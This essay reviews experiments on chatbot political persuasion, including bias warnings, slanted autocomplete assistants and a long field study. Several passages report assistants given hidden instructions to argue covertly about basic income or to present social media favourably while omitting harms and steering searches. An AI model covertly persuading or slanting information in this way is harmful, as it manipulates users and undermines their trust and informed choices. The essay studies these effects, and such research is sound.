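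Before the chat, each participant saw one of four screens. One was blank, and another carried an even-handed notice that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts. The other two warned Republicans that the model's training data leaned left, and Democrats that it leaned right. The stronger warning also included true facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photo of him with Nancy Pelosi (for Republicans) or Donald Trump (for Democrats).

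After the blank screen, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the stronger warning it fell by only 0.86:

(1.20 − 0.86) ÷ 1.20 ≈ 28 percent less persuasion

The 95 percent interval is 16 to 40 percent. The lighter warning cut persuasion by 23 percent. After the blank screen, 34.4 percent of people gave up their misconception entirely, compared with 22.1 percent after the stronger warning. The even-handed notice had no detectable effect, and the upper end of its interval is a reduction of about 17 percent.

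The warning may have reduced the chat's persuasive effect by more than 28 percent. The researchers selected people who had just endorsed a misconception, and some of them would probably have endorsed it less strongly the second time even without a chat. If that accounted for 0.3 of the 1.20 points, the warning would have removed 0.34 of the remaining 0.90, or 38 percent.

A warning can reduce persuasion without mentioning a political party. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning said that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy in the first experiment, and Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions in the second. On a 100-point scale, the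 warning reduced the model's effect by 1.8 points in the first experiment and 3.2 in the second, though the second result narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = .053). The pooled estimate is that warnings cut persuasion by 48 percent, with an interval from 37 to 60.

That estimate depends on the method of averaging. The paper also reports that warnings reduced the shift by a pooled 2.06 points, which is only 24 percent of the average 8.42-point shift without a warning. The earlier estimate pools percentages and this one pools points, and the two can differ because the shift without a warning varied widely between topics. A reduction of somewhere between a quarter and a half seems a fair reading, and it fits the 28 percent that DiGiuseppe and Robison found.

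It's unclear why this general warning worked when the even-handed notice did not. The notice described a machine that makes mistakes although its makers try to prevent them, while the warning raised the possibility that someone had set the machine up to persuade. People may discount a source more for having a motive than for being fallible. But the topics, models and samples also differed, so settling the question would require testing both messages in the same experiment.

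### Distrusting a source and noticing a slant

People who distrust a source give less weight to everything from it, true or false, without needing to find a fault. A rumour is enough to create this distrust. Noticing a slant means finding something in the text itself, such as an account of a strike that puts all the disruption first and the free meals last, and usually takes some knowledge of the subject.

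The warnings in these experiments seem to have worked through distrust. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the same model with the same instructions became less persuasive both to Republicans who had read that it leaned left and to Democrats who had read that it leaned right. It seems unlikely that both groups detected a real slant against their own side. After the stronger warning, people wrote more and argued back more, with little sign of disengagement. In their second experiment, Orchinik and Rand also told some people exactly which position the model would argue for, and this worked no better than the general warning.

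Warnings can help people keep their misconceptions when the model is right, as happened in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, where the model's arguments supported the economists' consensus. Their stronger warning also reduced trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations and willingness to let AI challenge one's opinions again by 0.20. Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of trust in AI, but they did not test whether their warning also makes people resist accurate corrections.

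In both studies the model argued for a position, so a suspicious person could see what to argue against. A history that takes no position gives readers nothing specific to argue against, so a warning might make them uneasy without helping them see which sentence is slanted. Fisher and colleagues asked people whether they had noticed a bias, but their analysis couldn't show whether noticing helped.

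### Suggestions that finish the user's sentence

Researchers can test persuasion without giving people an opponent to argue against by using writing assistants that suggest how to complete a sentence. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, describes an early experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those whose assistant favoured one side took that side in their paragraph twice as often as people who wrote without AI. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

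In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) tested biased writing assistants in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In a survey after the writing task, people's attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. Most participants did not realise that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them. Warning people about the bias, either before or after they used the assistant, did not reduce the shift.

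One possible explanation is that warnings protect people mainly by prompting them to argue back. A person who accepts a suggestion has written the sentence themselves, and people tend to adjust their opinions to match what they have written. If so, warnings should also do little against a slanted summary or history. But no experiment has given people the same warning in a chat and in a writing task, so the wording of the warnings could explain the difference instead. The suggestions also supplied arguments for one side, so their effect can't be attributed to framing alone.

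### Eight weeks with a quietly persuasive assistant

Velez and colleagues are among the very few researchers who have studied persuasion in conditions close to ordinary use. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The assistant worked like a commercial chatbot, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 by default, and users could switch to Claude Sonnet 5. Participants used it for four weeks before the main experiment so that they would become familiar with it and trust it.

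The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income. Another 1,106 used the assistant without those instructions, and 632 did the same but had one openly persuasive chat at the end. During the eight-week treatment, the researchers paid participants $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations.

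The assistant had hidden instructions to mention basic income in passing when a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, and to add "one or two sentences" for or against it. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only if there was a natural opening.

The researchers expected nearly everyone in the hidden-persuasion group to encounter the subject of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested conversations about money on the home page. All three groups got these changes, so they still differed only in their assigned persuasion. By the end, 60 percent of the hidden-persuasion group had seen the assistant mention basic income at least once. The assistant mentioned it in about 3.4 percent of their conversations.

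Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open chat. Weekly surveys, which included only one of the three basic-income questions, showed no detectable effect in any week and no clear upward trend. On the hypothetical ballot, hidden persuasion shifted the vote by 1 percentage point (95 percent interval, −1.6 to 3.7).

### Why rarity explains only part of the gap

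If rarity were the whole explanation, the people whom the argument reached would have moved as far as those in the open chat. Assignment raised the share who received the intended argument by 51 percentage points. (This is lower than 60 percent because some mentions of basic income did not argue the assigned side.) The average effect across the group would then have been:

0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18 standard deviations

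The researchers estimate an effect of 0.068 for people who received the argument because of their assignment, roughly a fifth of the effect of the open chat. The tenfold gap therefore arises because only about half the group got the argument and because it was about a fifth as effective when they did.

Repeating the argument didn't seem to make it more persuasive. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would give for the argument. The third of people with the most predicted openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the effect on them was no larger.

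The hidden argument was also much shorter. In a typical conversation where it appeared, the sentences about basic income came to 54 words, compared with 212 words from the model in the open chat. Someone asking for help with a household budget may also pay little attention to an aside about national policy.

The comparison was less equal because people answered the final questions immediately after the open chat but might have seen the hidden arguments weeks earlier. The estimated effect of receiving the argument was 0.14 standard deviations among people who had given the assistant an opportunity to make it in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.087 among those who had done so in the previous seven days. This pattern is consistent with the effect fading over time, but the groups may differ in other ways because people's own use of the assistant determined who was in each group.

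The effect of the open chat would probably have faded too. If it had faded as fast as the effects of the GPT-4o chats in the UK experiments, it would have fallen from 0.36 to about 0.14 within a month, only about twice the estimate for people who received the hidden argument. Velez and colleagues planned a second survey four weeks later that could have tested this, but they cancelled it because the first effect was so small.

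### A favourable slant in an assigned chat

In a side experiment on the same platform, Velez and colleagues tested the effect of hidden instructions when people did discuss the subject. In July 2026, before the main experiment, they paid participants to talk to the assistant about social media. They randomly instructed the assistant either to give a balanced account or to argue that social media benefits mental health, not volunteer any harms, and steer web searches towards favourable evidence.

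| Time of survey | Effect of the favourable version against the balanced one, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| During the experiment | 0.168 |
| Three weeks later | 0.101 |
| Five to eight weeks later | 0.06 to 0.08 |
| About nine weeks later | 0.03, not distinguishable from zero |

The effect came mainly from two statements: that using social media too much harms young people's mental health, and that scientists agree social media is harmful. Support for banning children under 16 from social media hardly changed. So people's beliefs about the evidence seem to have changed more than their policy views.

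This experiment comes closer to testing framing than the one on basic income did, because both versions discussed the same subject and one of them was balanced. But the favourable version argued a case and left out harms that the balanced version covered, so people received different information as well as a different emphasis. The researchers also did not preregister this experiment.

The main experiment is further still from framing-only influence. It tested covert advocacy, in which the assistant argued for one side and hid its purpose. The assistant also added a policy argument to answers that would usually not have mentioned basic income. A test of framing-only influence would vary only the emphasis of answers to people who had asked about basic income. The assistant wouldn't have to bring up the topic itself, and the slant might be harder to spot, but it would reach only people who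 asked. The 0.034 figure therefore doesn't estimate framing-only influence or show whether that influence would be larger or smaller.

### How often people discuss politics with a chatbot

The argument from rarity depends on how often politics comes up. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 Claude conversations from one week in September, and Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives figures for Election Day. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* uses data that Anthropic released for April and May. Velez and colleagues counted conversations about the midterm elections on their own platform.

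| Source and period in 2026 | What counted | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Free Systems, April and May | Politics and public record | About 0.5% |
| Velez and colleagues, August and September | The midterm elections | 0.74% |
| Anthropic, September | Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Anthropic, September | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Anthropic, September | Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
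| Anthropic, Election Day | Politics, broadly defined | About 10% |
| Anthropic, Election Day | Elections or voting | More than 5% |

The figures of 0.5 and 5.75 percent are consistent because Anthropic's broad category also includes policy research and help with government services. In all of the sources, political conversations are a small share of the total in ordinary weeks. People mostly want information in these conversations. Free Systems found that only 3 percent of them ended in advice or a recommendation.

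On Election Day, however, conversations about elections or voting were about ten times as common as in September. Anthropic also reports that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Many voters know little about these contests, so a slanted answer might influence them more than it would in a presidential race.

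A small share of conversations can also involve a much larger share of people. Take someone who has ten conversations a week for eight weeks. If each had an independent 0.51 percent chance of being about elections or voting, the chance of at least one such conversation would be:

1 − 0.9949<sup>80</sup> ≈ 0.34

The true share of users is probably lower, because political conversations cluster among people interested in politics. But surveys suggest that this use is fairly common. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, by Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, includes a survey of 2,499 UK adults just after the 2024 general election. In the run-up to the vote, 32 percent of chatbot users, or about 13 percent of eligible voters, had used a chatbot to look up political information.

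### Chatbots compared with internet search

People who don't ask a chatbot about politics may look for the answer elsewhere, so chatbots should be compared with other sources. In the first trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 1,147 people researched topics such as immigration and climate change with either a chatbot or a search engine. Their beliefs in true and false statements became more accurate with both tools. The estimated difference between the tools was 0.02, compared with a learning effect of 0.26. The interval for that difference ran from −0.09 to 0.13, so either tool could have a moderate advantage. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes, and search engine users took about 20.

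Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* found much the same in two US experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no outside help, and about as much as people who used Google.

The UK trial also measured political attitudes. Doing research made people somewhat more progressive, by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. This suggests that the chatbots had little slant relative to search results. It doesn't show that either source was neutral, because a slant they shared wouldn't show up in the comparison. The shift might also have come from the facts people learned.

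In a second trial, with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to persuade people or to support whatever they already believed. Neither instruction had a detectable effect on people's beliefs compared with the ordinary model. But the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, and the reported estimate does not separate the two sides, so shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out. The trial is therefore better evidence about ordinary chatbots than about chatbots told to persuade, and it may not contradict the large effects of open advocacy.

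### Do survey experiments overstate the risk?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments "likely overstate" the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots can't force their users into openly persuasive conversations. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, similarly argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, says there is no evidence of AI persuasion in the real world. But a one-percentage-point shift would be very hard to detect in an election, which has no control group.

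The conclusion of Velez and colleagues is well supported for hidden instructions about one policy. But their experiment favoured persuasion, because they chose an issue on which few Americans have fixed views, paid people to keep chatting and added features that steered conversations towards economics. They expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue.

The experiment had other limits, so a determined company might achieve a larger effect. The researchers changed only the assistant's instructions. They did not train the model to persuade, although such training made some models more persuasive in the UK experiments. Participants had used the assistant for only four weeks when the treatment began. The consent form also said they might see persuasive information, and the results on warnings suggest that this alone could have made them more resistant.

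A company whose assistant argued more often or more forcefully could lose users, though the experiment didn't show people leaving. Even with the restrained instructions, people in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly more likely than the control group to say the assistant was biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and trying to persuade them (by 0.13). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (both by 0.11). But they did not use it detectably less during the eight weeks, and they trusted it about as much as other participants did.

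Whether survey experiments overstate the effect also depends on what one wants to know. They estimate the effect of a persuasive conversation on the people who have it, but the political effect also depends on how many people that is. Taken at face value, the ballot figures (1 point for hidden instructions and 21 for open chats) mean that hidden instructions for every user would shift as many votes as open chats with about 5 percent of them. The hidden effect on votes may be zero, but a provider can change the instructions for all its users at once, while a campaign has to win people's attention one at a time.

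Campaigns that use other methods also have to pay for attention. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. On those figures, AI has only a modest price advantage because it is hard to get people into a chat.

The argument from rarity is weakest for people who bring up politics themselves. Velez and colleagues suggest that these are often politically engaged people, whose minds are hard to change. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar ballot measure on Election Day seems less likely to fit that description. A slanted chatbot would already have that person's attention and could mislead or sway them without inserting an argument they hadn't asked for.
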